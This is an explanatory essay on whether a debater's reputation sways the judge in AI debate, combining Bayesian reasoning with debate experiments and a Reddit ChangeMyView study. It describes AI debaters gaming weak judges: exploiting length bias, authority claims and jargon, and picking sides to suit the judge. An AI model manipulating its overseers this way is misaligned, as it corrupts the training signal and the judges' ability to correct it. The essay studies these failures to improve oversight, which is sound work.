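# Does a debater's reputation sway the judge in AI debate? Evidence from persuasion research and debate experiments

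## How AI debate works and how a debater's reputation could reach the judge

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose answers people cannot check. Two AI debaters defend opposing answers to a question and attack each other's case, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, picks the winner. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), written at OpenAI, proposed the method. Debate is still one of the main approaches to scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors.

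The need for debate comes from how developers train language models. People compare or rate a model's answers, and training then pushes the model towards answers that people rate highly. This works when raters can tell a good answer from a bad one, but when they can't, the model learns to give answers that merely look right. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) gives three examples of answers that are hard to judge: confirming the solution to a graduate physics problem takes expertise, evaluating a literature review takes time, and finding a subtle timing bug in a program takes careful reasoning. Newer systems make judging harder still. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) notes that even an expert would struggle to judge the full output of an autonomous AI agent directly, and *Automated Alignment is Harder Than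 You Think* (2026) warns that when AI systems do safety research, their solutions may rest on arguments that humans cannot evaluate.

Irving and colleagues explain debate using the board game Go. If a superhuman program proposes a move, a novice cannot tell whether it is good. But the novice can ask a second copy of the program for a countermove, then ask the first copy to answer that, and so on to the end of the game, when anyone who knows the rules can count the score. Playing the game out this way lets the novice judge a move they could not have evaluated alone. Who the players are does not affect how a Go game is scored. A debate in ordinary language, however, ends with a judge's opinion of who argued better, and things other than the arguments can influence that opinion.

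### The protocol and its central hypothesis

The 2018 protocol has five steps:

1. Both debaters receive the question.
2. Each debater states an answer.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides which debater won.
5. The debaters collect their rewards. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss, and training pushes each to maximise its chance of winning.

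The judge follows a simple instruction, such as to pick the debater who "said the most useful true thing". The debates are mainly for training. After training, the system can give its answer and stop after step 2.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model to play both "Alice", who solves a mathematics problem, and "Bob", who criticises the solution. A weaker model votes eight times on each exchange. If six votes go to Alice, Alice receives a reward of 0.75 and Bob 0.25. They left the correct answer out of the reward because the method is for problems where nobody has it to hand. Anything that wins votes therefore earns reward, whether or not it has to do with the mathematics.

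Under the original rules, each debater chooses which answer to defend, and both may choose the same one. In many later experiments, the organisers assign the sides instead. For example, in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned one human debater to defend the right answer to a reading-comprehension question and the other to defend a wrong one. This difference matters for reputation because a judge may learn something from which side a well-informed debater chooses, but can learn nothing from a random assignment. Michael and colleagues also introduced the usual comparison condition, consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer unopposed.

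The method depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, a debater who defends a falsehood should expect the opponent to expose it, and training should drive both debaters towards honest answers. In their example about choosing a holiday, Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice says the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge sees only one path through the full tree of considerations about beaches, prices and flights. Because each debater picked its strongest reply at every turn, that path is evidence about the rest of the tree.

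The judge need not know the answer in advance or find the flaw in a bad argument unaided. But *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) points out that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as one. The judge must then also decide the debate on that basis. For debate to work, according to *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), truthful arguments must have a systematic advantage in convincing the judge. The original paper's theoretical guarantees assume a judge of limited ability who makes no mistakes, but the paper also raised the concern that people would favour conclusions they already believed.

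Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, describe debate as an amplifier. It adds reasoning power and removes bias if the judge is strong enough, but it magnifies a weak judge's flaws because the debaters learn to exploit them. They suspect that a threshold of judging ability separates the two cases, but call this only an intuition. Random errors favour each side about equally over many debates, but debaters can learn to exploit a judge who always errs in the same direction. The UK AI Security Institute's *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) therefore names systematic human error as a weak point of debate. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, use the term "judge hacking" for AI systems learning to exploit the judge's biases. Deferring to a reputable speaker would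 be a systematic error whenever the speaker is wrong.

### An example debate

Suppose a county installs speed cameras on twenty stretches of road, and a judge must decide whether the cameras reduced crashes there. Alice argues that they did, and Bob argues that they didn't. Both debaters have seen the crash records and may quote from them, but the judge has not seen them. Software checks every quotation, so neither debater can invent a figure.

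Alice opens by saying that crashes at the twenty sites fell from 200 in the year before the cameras to 140 in the year after, a drop of 30 per cent. Bob replies that the county picked those sites because they had just had an unusually bad year, and that twenty other sites with an equally bad year and no cameras also went from 200 crashes to 140. Alice answers that drivers who hear about cameras slow down everywhere, so the cameras caused the drop at the other sites too. In the last turn, Bob quotes the location of the other sites, a different county three hours' drive away.

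Bob has the stronger argument. An exceptionally bad year is usually followed by a more ordinary one, with or without cameras, and the comparison sites show a fall of the same size. Alice's figures are accurate but do not support the conclusion. This is a judgement about argument validity, which here means whether the reasons given support the conclusion (a looser sense than in formal logic).

Persuasiveness, by contrast, is how far an argument moves the judge. Alice's opening may well persuade, since it offers one large number and a simple story of cause and effect. Bob's reply takes more work because the judge has to keep two groups of roads in mind and see why it matters how the county chose them. A hurried judge could follow every sentence and still be persuaded by Alice's 30 per cent figure.

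Suppose the judge also knows that Alice has won nine of the last ten debates. This changes Alice's reputation but not the crash records or the transcript. A debater's reputation is what the judge believes about it from its name, credentials or past record, apart from the present argument. If a judge who would have voted for Bob now votes for Alice, reputation has decided the debate. If Bob had held that record instead, a judge might have voted for Bob without following the point about the comparison sites. The verdict would have been correct, but it would still have taught the debaters that a good record wins rather than a good refutation.

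### Four routes to the judge

A debater's reputation can reach the judge through a displayed name or score, a record the judge remembers from earlier debates, a claim of authority in the text, or a style the judge recognises or takes for an expert's. An identity cue is anything that tells or suggests to the judge who is speaking, such as a name, label, score or recognisable style.

The simplest way for a debater's reputation to reach the judge is through a displayed name or score. The judge's screen might show "Alice, 90 per cent wins" beside each statement. Debate researchers routinely produce such scores. Michael and colleagues ranked their debaters on leaderboards, and Arnesen and colleagues ran tournaments between successive versions of their debating model and gave each version a chess-style rating. Neither team used the scores as labels. Arnesen and colleagues gave their judge, an AI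 model, a transcript in which the debaters appeared in random order, and Michael and colleagues hid participants' identities from one another until everyone had filled in a feedback form. Hiding identities is a form of anonymisation, which means removing identity cues before the judge reads the arguments.

A judge can remember a debater's record without seeing it on the screen, as long as something constant, such as a name, identifies the debater. If the same debater appears as "Alice" week after week, a regular judge will form a view of Alice. The judge's view may also come from outside the debates. Recchia and colleagues worry that simply knowing a model is right about most hard questions will lead judges to defer to it, strongly enough to make an oversight method less effective.

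An authority claim is a debater's own statement that it, or its source, is expert or trustworthy. For example, Alice could write that road-safety agencies across the country rely on Alice's analyses. The judge can look up the crash figures in the records but not this claim, which takes only one sentence to make. The usual answer is that the opponent will deal with it. When asked in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* whether debate would train models to manipulate, Julian Michael replied that one has to rely on the other debater to point out the manipulation. That is reasonable, but a rebuttal takes up space. Carro and colleagues limited debaters to 100 words a turn, and under such a limit every sentence Bob writes about Alice's credentials leaves less room to discuss the comparison sites.

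Writing style can convey a debater's reputation or apparent expertise in two ways, even when names are hidden. The judge may recognise a particular debater's habits of writing and remember that debater's record. Michael and colleagues evidently thought this possible among their 19 participants, who debated and judged one another over several months, since the feedback form asked each of them whether they knew or could guess who else had taken part. Or the judge may recognise nobody but assume from the language that the debater is an expert. Liu and colleagues call this pro-jargon bias, the tendency to take technical or professional-sounding language as a sign of credibility, rigour or expertise even when it adds no information. Alice could report "a 30 per cent reduction in collision incidence across treated segments" without adding anything new. When Michael and colleagues used GPT-4 as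 a debater, they told it to keep a casual tone and not to waste words trying to sound smart.

The last two routes, authority claims and expert vocabulary, make it hard to separate persuasiveness from reputation. Both are part of the text, so a judge still sees them in an anonymous transcript. But they work by changing what the judge believes about the speaker, not by giving a better reason to think that the cameras failed or succeeded.

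The original protocol happens to limit how much a debater's reputation can sway the judge. Irving et al. proposed using the same trained network for both debaters to keep them evenly matched, since a much stronger debater might tell lies that its opponent could not refute. Arnesen et al., Kenton et al., and Carro et al. all had a model debate against itself too. Two copies of one model have the same name and credentials, so displaying either truthfully gives the judge no reason to prefer one side.

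A debater's remembered record also loses most of its influence. A judge may still come to distrust whoever plays the critic if critics have often bluffed. A judge who knows which answer the model gave before the debate may also side with that answer because the model is usually right. Recchia and colleagues therefore say that, ideally, the judge should not know which side the model favours.

Using copies of the same model as debaters does not prevent them from differing in authority claims or style. One copy can boast or write like a consultant's report when the other does not. Bob could reply that he is the same model as Alice and has any expertise she has, but the judge would still have to give that reply proper weight. Shared training also does not guarantee that surface advantages cancel out. In early runs by Kenton and colleagues, Alice and Bob were the same network, but the judge favoured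 length, so Bob's criticisms grew longer and won on almost every problem until the researchers imposed a word limit.

How much these cues matter probably depends on how hard the judge has to work. Cognitive load is the demand a task makes on attention and working memory, and length, difficulty, distraction and time pressure all raise it. In systematic processing, a person judges a message by working through its reasons, for example by comparing the two groups of roads. In heuristic processing, they rely on a simple cue such as the speaker's expertise, for example by voting for Alice because she usually wins. Irving and Askell expect people to rely mainly on fast, heuristic judgement when they answer questions directly. Recchia and colleagues cite a research review which found that cognitive load worsens automation bias, the habit of assuming that a machine's answer is correct.

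Debate is meant for questions that are hard for the judge to evaluate. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of 100 statements in which the judge can understand only three at a time, or a dispute over one line of a proof that runs to thousands of pages, in mathematics the judge has never studied. Narrowing the dispute to a single checkable step is supposed to make the judge's task easy, so that the judge has little need to rely on a debater's reputation. Experiments can test whether this works by examining how far reputation still sways the verdict when an opponent answers every argument, whether its influence grows as the arguments become harder to follow, and which rules of debate can prevent it.

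## When a judge is right to count a debater's reputation

Judges are often right to consider a debater's reputation. Someone choosing between two medical treatments is right to give a doctor's argument more weight than an anonymous blog's, because doctors are right about medicine more often. Relying on reputation is a mistake when it carries no information about the answer, or when the judge gives it more weight than that information justifies. A judge can use probability theory to work out the right weight.

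### Bayes' rule and unreliable sources

Bayes' rule sets how far a piece of evidence should change a belief, and it is simplest to state in odds. Suppose the judge in the speed-camera debate starts out thinking it as likely as not that the cameras reduced crashes. Those are even odds, 1 to 1. When new evidence arrives, the judge asks how probable that evidence would be if the cameras had worked, and how probable it would be if they hadn't. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the likelihood ratio, and

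new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

A ratio of 3 turns even odds into 3 to 1, or 75 per cent. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, because the evidence was equally likely either way. Evidence with a ratio below 1 counts against the cameras.

*Argument Content and Argument Source* (Hahn, Harris and Corner, 2009) uses this rule to work out how much it should matter who makes an argument. *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2002) gives a simple version of the calculation. In its model, a source is either fully reliable and reports the truth, or a randomiser whose reports have no connection with the truth, and the judge doesn't know which. Suppose the judge thinks Alice is 60 per cent likely to be reliable, and that an unreliable Alice would say the cameras worked half the time, whether or not they did. If the cameras worked, the probability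 that Alice says they worked is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. If they didn't, it is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Her claim therefore has a likelihood ratio of 4, and should raise the judge's probability that the cameras worked from 50 to 80 per cent.

That 80 per cent is also a ceiling. If the judge has only Alice's word for it, even a claim to have fifty studies doesn't remove the chance that Alice is a randomiser. Hahn and colleagues show that belief levels off for partly reliable sources, however strong the evidence they report. Evidence that the judge can check has no such ceiling. In the speed-camera debate, software verifies the quotations, so the crash figures should count the same whoever quotes them.

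People seem to combine source and content in roughly this way, at least with short messages. Hahn and colleagues gave 97 sixth-form students dialogues in which, for example, a speaker argues that a drug is safe because one experiment, or fifty, found no side effects. The speaker had read this either in the journal *Science* or in a circular email. The students rated how convinced the listener should be. A better source and more experiments each raised the ratings, and together they raised them by more than the sum of their separate effects, as a multiplicative rule would predict. In a second experiment, 120 undergraduates read a recommendation for an energy drink from a consumer watchdog or a spam email. The watchdog changed their beliefs significantly more than the spam email only when the argument was of middling strength, and not when it was full of test results. The rating scale was too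 coarse to calculate likelihood ratios, so we don't know whether the participants gave the source the right weight.

### Assigned sides and chosen sides

What a judge can learn from a debater's name depends on how the debater came to defend its answer. Suppose Alice is a renowned expert on road safety, but a coin toss decides which side Alice takes. In Bovens and Hartmann's terms, the coin toss makes Alice a randomiser. Alice had a 50 per cent chance of arguing for the cameras whether or not they work, so the likelihood ratio is 1. However expert Alice is, the judge should stay at even odds until the arguments begin.

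If Alice instead chooses which side to defend, and picks the correct answer 80 per cent of the time, whichever answer that is, the ratio is 0.8 divided by 0.2, or 4. The judge should then be 80 per cent confident in Alice's answer before reading the debate. Bob's opposition doesn't change this if the rules assigned Bob the other side. If Bob also chose, that choice counts against Alice's answer. If Bob is right 60 per cent of the time, Bob's ratio is 1.5, and dividing 4 by 1.5 leaves about 2.7, or 73 per cent, provided the two debaters make their mistakes independently. If they are equally accurate and choose opposite sides, their choices cancel out.

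Outside formal debates, people usually choose what they argue for, so the habit of trusting experts serves listeners fairly well. A judge who brings that habit to a debate with assigned sides will treat an expert's support for an answer as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4, when the ratio is actually 1.

The one exception is that, even with assigned sides, a reputation for honest reporting can matter when a debater states facts that the judge can't check. If Alice has never invented a fact, even when Alice had to defend a false answer, the judge has some reason to believe Alice's statement that drivers slowed down everywhere. But the judge still has to decide whether that statement supports the conclusion.

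### Why skill should make the judge more careful

A judge should adjust differently for a reputation for skill. Suppose an ordinary debater makes a convincing case 60 per cent of the time when its answer is true and 30 per cent when it is false. For a skilled debater, the figures are 90 and 75 per cent.

| What happens | Probability if the answer is true | Probability if the answer is false | Likelihood ratio | Judge's belief, from even odds |
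|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debater convinces | 60% | 30% | 2 | 67% |
| Skilled debater convinces | 90% | 75% | 1.2 | 55% |
| Ordinary debater fails to convince | 40% | 70% | 0.57 | 36% |
| Skilled debater fails to convince | 10% | 25% | 0.4 | 29% |

A convincing case deserves less belief when it comes from a debater known for skill, because such a debater could have made one for almost any answer. A skilled debater's failure to convince is stronger evidence against its answer than an ordinary debater's failure, since a skilled debater rarely fails when its answer is true.

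But skill doesn't necessarily lower the ratio. If the skilled debater's figures were 90 and 30 per cent, the ratio would be 3. Researchers can measure this by having a judge hear each side of the same question separately. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) includes a test of this kind on 100 school mathematics problems, where the score is the difference between the two runs.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, a Google DeepMind study, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) gave each of five debaters two chess-style ratings, one for debates in which it had the correct answer and one for debates in which it had the incorrect answer. Every debater did better with the correct answer, but this advantage did not clearly grow with the debater's overall rating. Khan and colleagues (2024) had found that it did grow, on a single reading task. A constant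 advantage is compatible with the falling ratio in the table because chess-style ratings measure odds. Having the correct answer multiplies the ordinary debater's odds of convincing the judge by 3.5 and the skilled debater's by 3. By that measure it helps both about equally, yet a convincing case from the skilled debater is much weaker evidence.

The judge needs to discount skill mainly when one debater is much better than the other, or when an adviser speaks unopposed. When two copies of one model debate and neither speaking order nor anything else favours a side, Alice's chances of winning with the true answer and with the false one must add up to 100 per cent. If the first is 75 per cent, the second is 25, so she is three times as likely to win with the true answer as with the false one. Greater skill cannot raise both chances.

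### A record of winning and a record of accuracy

A label such as "Alice, 90 per cent" could mean that judges voted for Alice in 90 per cent of debates or that her chosen answer was correct in 90 per cent of them, and a judge should respond very differently to each.

If Alice has won 90 per cent of a long series of debates with assigned sides, and had the true answer in half of them, she must have won at least 80 per cent of the debates in which her answer was false. Another win is therefore at most 1.25 times (1 divided by 0.8) as likely when her answer is true as when it is false, and should move an onlooker from even odds to no more than 56 per cent confidence in her answer. If she has instead chosen her own sides and picked the correct answer 90 per cent of the time, the ratio is 9, and 90 per cent confidence is justified as long as she chose her side this time too.

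Compiling a debater's record of accuracy requires knowing the correct answers independently of the judges' verdicts. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) simulated judges who had no such answers. They received ten reports from one source and trusted it more when it agreed with what they already believed, and less when it disagreed. These judges were barely more accurate than a judge whose trust never changed. When a source consistently reported the opposite of the truth, judges who began by mildly trusting it did not discover this. Counting how often a debater agrees with the judge is therefore a poor substitute for checking its answers.

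AI debate is meant for questions whose answers people can't check, so any record of accuracy has to come from other questions. Bovens and Hartmann describe testing instruments in the same way, as when an archaeologist tries a dating technique on artefacts that have their dates carved into them. They require the test cases to be roughly similar in nature to the case in question. That is hard to establish for AI debaters, because features such as length and difficulty affect both whether people can check a question and how accurately a debater answers it. A debater might also answer more carefully where it expects to be checked. If Alice is right 80 per cent of the time on checkable questions but 60 per cent on the rest, her ratio of right to wrong answers falls from 4 to 1.5. A judge who relies on her record from checkable questions will be 80 per cent confident when 60 per cent is justified.

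### Experiments in which debaters chose their side

Kenton and colleagues also measured how informative a debater's choice of answer would be, and how well its preferred answers did in debate. They used nine sets of questions with two possible answers each, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, long since superseded, as the debater. They asked the model each question directly to find its preferred answer. Then, in existing debates with assigned sides, they labelled the debater who happened to have that answer the "protagonist". The judges, models of equal or lesser ability, had read the debates with no sign of which answer the debater model preferred. The experiment therefore did not measure how judges respond to knowing about the choice.

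The model's preferred answer was correct on 88 per cent of questions about a text that only the debaters could read, 84 per cent of questions in areas such as mathematics and logic, and 71 per cent of questions involving images. If the model was equally accurate whichever answer was true, these figures give likelihood ratios of about 7.3, 5.3 and 2.4. A judge who ignored the arguments and always chose the model's preferred answer would have been right equally often.

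Such a judge would also have endorsed every mistake the model made. When the model's preferred answer was wrong, judges caught the error far more often in debate than in consultancy, where they heard only the model's case for it. When the preferred answer was right, they did somewhat worse in debate. Judges also caught consultants less often when the model preferred the wrong answer it was arguing for than when that answer had been assigned. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the questions the model gets wrong are harder than average. If so, a debater's average accuracy overstates its accuracy on the questions where the judge most needs help.

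The answer a model gives when asked directly may also differ from the side it would pick to win. Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, argues that the two can match even for an untrustworthy AI, because an AI trained to convince will choose true answers if they are easier to argue for convincingly. A commenter on the post objected that non-experts hearing one adviser may find falsehoods just as convincing, and offered to write plausible arguments both that the square root of 3 is rational and that it is irrational. In that case, a debater's choice shows which answer is easier to argue for, and its likelihood ratio could be close to 1, which would make it weak evidence of which answer is true.

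Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) found some support for the objection in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*. They established four models' opinions on 145 moral and other subjective questions by asking each question repeatedly and in different wordings. They then told each model that the judge leaned the other way and asked which side it wanted to defend. The models tended to pick the side that suited the judge. They were more persuasive when they argued for their own opinions, although another model rated the quality of their arguments against those opinions higher. The questions had no correct answers, so the study can't provide a likelihood ratio for truth, but it shows that a debater who knows its audience may not choose the answer it believes.

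In a later study, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), both debaters chose their positions. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, and a critic decided whether to agree with it. The judge marked solutions better with the critic than under consultancy in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge alone at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said.

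In the other two pairings, the critic was about as good as the judge alone, and debate didn't help. Those judges also checked less for themselves when there was a critic. For one of them, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, reviewers found independent checking in 67 to 82 per cent of correct verdicts without a critic and in 16 to 31 per cent with one. Elasky and colleagues describe these judges as summarising the critic's testimony instead of verifying it. Five pairings are too few to separate the effect of checking from that of the critic's ability, and the experiment covered only problems that software could mark.

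### Should judges see track records?

The case for showing judges a debater's record is that ignoring relevant evidence makes verdicts worse. Suppose Alice chose its side and has been right on 88 per cent of similar questions. A judge who doesn't know this starts at even odds when 88 per cent would be justified, and may be unable to make up the difference from the arguments. Hiding a real expert's name discards the same kind of information. A record can also protect the judge from being misled by a skilled persuader. A judge who knows that Alice convinces people of false answers 75 per cent of the time can treat being convinced as weaker evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 instead of 2.

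This argument is sound when someone needs a single answer, the debater chose its side, and its record measures accuracy on similar questions. It is much weaker in training, where the verdict is also the reward. Roger points out that a judge who learned always to trust the AI's choice would give it the maximum reward every time, so training could no longer correct it. An AI that is right 88 per cent of the time would also get full reward for the 12 per cent of answers it gets wrong. Roger therefore wants the judge to score the argument as if the AI had not chosen its side.

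A judge also can't always multiply the ratio for a debater's record by the ratio for its argument. A ratio of 4 for Alice's choice and 2 for a convincing case would give 8, or 89 per cent, but only if the second ratio still holds on the questions Alice gets wrong. If false answers are easiest to defend on those questions, the ratio for a convincing case is below 2 and the judge will be overconfident. Whoever uses the verdict can measure that overlap on questions with known answers, and can add the record after the judge has voted on the arguments alone. This keeps the information in the record without rewarding the debater for its reputation.

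## ChangeMyView 2013–2019: estimating what reputation adds to an argument

Bayes' rule gives the weight a debater's reputation should carry. To find out how much weight people actually give it, researchers have studied ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. The forum records who argued, what they wrote, what reputation they had at the time and whether they changed the poster's mind.

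On the ChangeMyView forum, a user who posts an opinion must hold it personally, explain it in at least 500 characters and be ready to discuss it within three hours, according to *Emergent Influence Networks in Good-Faith Online Discussions* (Dambanemuya, Romero and Horvát, 2024). Other users, called challengers, must question some part of the opinion in each direct reply. A poster who changes their mind answers the successful reply with a delta (the character Δ) and explains how their view changed. A program then confirms the delta and updates a leaderboard, according to *Winning Arguments* (Tan, Niculae and colleagues, 2016). The forum displays each challenger's delta total beside their name, so the poster sees it along with the argument.

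A poster differs from a judge in AI debate. The poster starts out committed to one answer, hears from many challengers and may award several deltas or none. Challengers pick which opinions to dispute, so they choose their side. The score beside a challenger's name only records wins, since nobody checks whether the poster was right to change their mind.

### What ten more points are worth

*Influence via Ethos* (Manzoor, Chen, Lee and Smith; preprint 2020, *Management Science* 2024) studies the forum's exchanges from March 2013 to October 2019, treating each challenger's exchange with a poster as one debate. The data contain 1,026,201 debates over 91,730 opinions, and 3.5 per cent of the debates ended in a delta. A challenger's reputation is the number of posters they had persuaded before the current debate.

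*Influence via Ethos* estimates, as its main result, that ten additional reputation points raise the probability of persuading the poster by 31 per cent over the platform average. Because that average is only 3.5 per cent, the success rate rises to about 4.6 per cent, a gain of roughly one percentage point.

Ten points is also a large difference on this forum. The challenger had one point or none in half of all debates, although a few prolific users raised the average to 15.9. Someone who persuaded posters at the average rate would need nearly 300 debates to earn ten points. In *Equitable Persuasion in Incentivized Deliberation*, a conference talk on the study, Manzoor (2020) estimated that replying 24 places later lowers a challenger's chance of success by about 0.9 percentage points, which is roughly as much as ten points of reputation raise it.

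The increase from 3.5 to 4.6 per cent is only about one percentage point, but it multiplies the odds of success by about 1.3. If the same multiplier applied to two otherwise evenly matched debaters, the one with ten more reputation points would win about 57 per cent of the time. The study doesn't show that it would apply, because changing a committed poster's mind is a different task from choosing between two debaters. Still, the forum's low success rate doesn't by itself make the influence of reputation negligible.

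### Separating reputation from skill

People with many deltas would probably win more often even if nobody could see their scores, because good arguers earn more deltas. *Characteristics of persuasive deltaboard members on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView* compared the forum's top persuaders with equally active users who persuaded fewer people. The top persuaders were more likely to cite external evidence and wrote longer comments. A simple comparison of high and low scorers would therefore mix the effect of better comments with any effect of the score.

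Manzoor first controls for skill, which he measures as the share of previous debates in which a challenger persuaded the poster. Suppose Maya has persuaded 20 posters in 400 debates and Tom has persuaded one poster in 20 debates. Both succeeded 5 per cent of the time, so they count as equally skilled, but Maya has 20 points and Tom has one. If Maya now does better than Tom, her higher score may be the reason.

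Maya has also had far more practice. To see whether practice matters, Manzoor tracked the same challengers across about 947,000 debates. Each previous debate was associated with a change of about 0.0001 percentage points in the chance of success, too small to distinguish from zero. Manzoor takes this to support the assumption that users don't become more persuasive with experience.

The result also raises doubts about the reputation effect, because challengers earn points as they gain experience. In these data, they had on average about 6.5 points for every hundred previous debates. At the published rate, those points should raise the success rate by about 0.7 percentage points, but the practice check implies a change of only about 0.01. Both estimates could be right if the first few points matter much more than later ones, because the most prolific users, who already have hundreds of debates,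 strongly influence the practice check. Alternatively, veterans may put less effort into each reply, which would cancel out the benefit of their scores.

Another difficulty is that challengers choose whom to argue with, and experienced ones may be good at spotting posters who are ready to change their minds. To address this, Manzoor compares challengers who replied to the same opinion, a technique called opinion fixed effects. Each opinion gets its own baseline, so a stubborn poster lowers the baseline for Maya and Tom alike, and the comparison uses only the difference between them. The average opinion drew about eleven challengers, so there are many such comparisons.

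Two challengers with the same past success rate who reply to the same post may still differ in ways the data don't record. Manzoor and colleagues therefore look for what economists call an instrument, here a source of differences in reputation that is unrelated to how well someone argues. They use the challenger's mean past position, which is their average place in the queue of replies in previous debates.

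The instrument works because early replies win more deltas. Among posts that attracted at least ten challengers, Tan and colleagues found that the first two challengers were three times as likely to succeed as the tenth. They also found this advantage among people taking part for the first time, which suggests that it doesn't simply reflect keen, experienced users replying first. Manzoor's explanation is that a poster's attention declines and that earlier challengers have already used the good arguments. Two equally able people could therefore end up with different scores because one happened to see posts sooner.

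The calculation then has two parts. One measures how much reputation changes with past position, and the other measures how much success in the present debate changes with it. Dividing the second by the first gives the effect of a point:

effect of one point = change in present success per place ÷ change in reputation per place.

In Manzoor's data, an average past position ten places nearer the front went with about 1.8 more points of reputation. For the published estimate to hold, the same difference in position must also go with about 0.2 percentage points more success today. Dividing 0.2 by 1.8 gives 0.11 percentage points per point of reputation, or 1.1 for ten points. The link between past position and reputation is statistically strong, with an F-statistic above 3,000, when researchers often look for at least 10. But the effect is small. Moving someone's reputation by ten points would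 take a change of about 55 places in their average past position, so the ten-point figure assumes that the effects of many small differences add up linearly.

The division gives the right answer only if past position affects present success through reputation alone. This condition could fail if, for example, challengers pick opinions where they expect to reply early, because replying early helps directly. Manzoor therefore also controls for the challenger's position in the present debate. No statistical test can establish that past position has no other effect on present success. *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms (2019)*, which uses instruments to study reputation on the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, also has to argue for this condition instead of testing it.

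### Controlling for what the challengers wrote

Controlling for the text of the replies offers some protection if that condition fails. If quick thinkers tend to reply early and also argue well, for example, past position would predict present success even if nobody looked at scores. Manzoor reasons that a hidden trait like this would probably work through what the challenger writes, so the text control should remove most of its influence.

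The method for doing this is double machine learning, which uses prediction to strip out the part of each variable that the text can explain. It has three steps:

1. On one part of the data, neural networks learn to predict five things from a reply's words and the opinion it answers: whether the reply wins, and the challenger's reputation, skill, present position and mean past position.
2. On the rest of the data, the researchers subtract each prediction from the true value. If the network gives a reply a 4 per cent chance and it wins, 0.96 is left over. If it loses, −0.04 is left over.
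3. The researchers repeat the instrument calculation on these leftovers.

Splitting the data matters because a large network can memorise its training replies. Its predictions for those replies would then be too good, and subtracting them would remove real effects along with those of the text. If the networks predict well, a reputation effect that remains after the third step is due to something other than the reply's wording.

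### Long replies and long opinions

If posters use reputation as a shortcut, it should count for more when an argument takes more work to read. Manzoor tested this by splitting the debates by length and calculating reputation's share of the combined effect of reputation and skill. The share was 82 per cent for short replies and 89 per cent for long ones. The pattern reversed for the length of the poster's own opinion, with a share of 90 per cent for short opinions and 83 per cent for long ones.

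Manzoor interprets a long reply as a heavier cognitive load and a long opinion as a sign that the poster cares about the issue and will make the effort to think. On this reading, the results fit Bilancini and Boncinelli's theory, in *Rational Attitude Change by Reference Cues when Information Elaboration Requires Effort* (2018), that people rely on a cue when working through the message would take more effort.

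Both differences are seven percentage points, and the talk gives no margins of error. The change looks bigger as a ratio, since reputation has about four and a half times the weight of skill in short replies and about eight times in long ones. But reputation already accounts for most of the combined effect both when the reply is short and when the poster has written a long opinion. If these figures are right, load somewhat strengthens an influence that exists without it, and keeping arguments short would not remove that influence.

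Reputation's share can also rise either because reputation matters more or because skill matters less, and only the first would mean that posters rely more on the score. The lengths of opinions and replies weren't randomly assigned. Long replies come disproportionately from the forum's best persuaders, and posters who write long opinions may differ from other posters in many ways besides how much they care. Length is a crude measure of difficulty too, since a long anecdote may be easier to follow than three lines of statistics. The pattern gives some, but not strong, support to the idea that reputation has more influence in harder debates.

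### Does reputation count "beyond validity"?

The abstract of *Influence via Ethos* states that reputation affects persuasion "above and beyond the validity, strength, and presentation of their arguments". This is the study's most important claim for AI debate, because a judge who prefers the reputable debater only when that debater has the better argument is judging correctly.

The text control in the 2020 version can't support the claim on its own. It represents each reply by the words it contains, from a vocabulary of 4,926, and ignores their order. In the speed-camera debate, one person might write, "Crashes fell at camera sites but not at other sites, so the cameras worked," and another might write, "Crashes fell at other sites but not at camera sites, so the cameras worked." The first gives a reason for its conclusion and the second gives a reason against it, but the network can't distinguish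 them because they contain the same words.

A reply's vocabulary also doesn't capture some features of presentation that are easier to measure than validity. Tan and colleagues paired similar replies to the same post, one of which had won a delta, and trained models to pick the winner. A model using only the replies' words was right 59.6 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, while one that measured how each reply's language related to the poster's was right 65.1 per cent of the time. The most useful single feature was how much the reply's words differed from those in the original post.

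In the 2020 analysis, the networks seem to have removed even less than this. Manzoor reports their prediction errors on replies they had not been trained on. For predicting success, the cross-entropy error was 0.152, where lower is better. Ignoring the text and giving every reply the platform's average chance of success would score about 0.153. For mean past position, the network's typical error was 13.2 places, while the instrument itself varied by about 13.0. Subtracting predictions that are no better than the average leaves the data almost unchanged. Since the same networks had to account for differences between opinions, the comparison within each opinion may also have been looser than intended.

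The second of these numbers can be read more favourably. If a reply's words don't help predict its author's past position, perhaps early and late repliers argue equally well. The instrument would then be sound and the study would hardly need a text control, because an instrument that is as good as random would also balance the validity of the arguments, even if no one measured it. The claim about validity therefore depends almost entirely on whether habitual early repliers differ from habitual late ones in anything but their scores.

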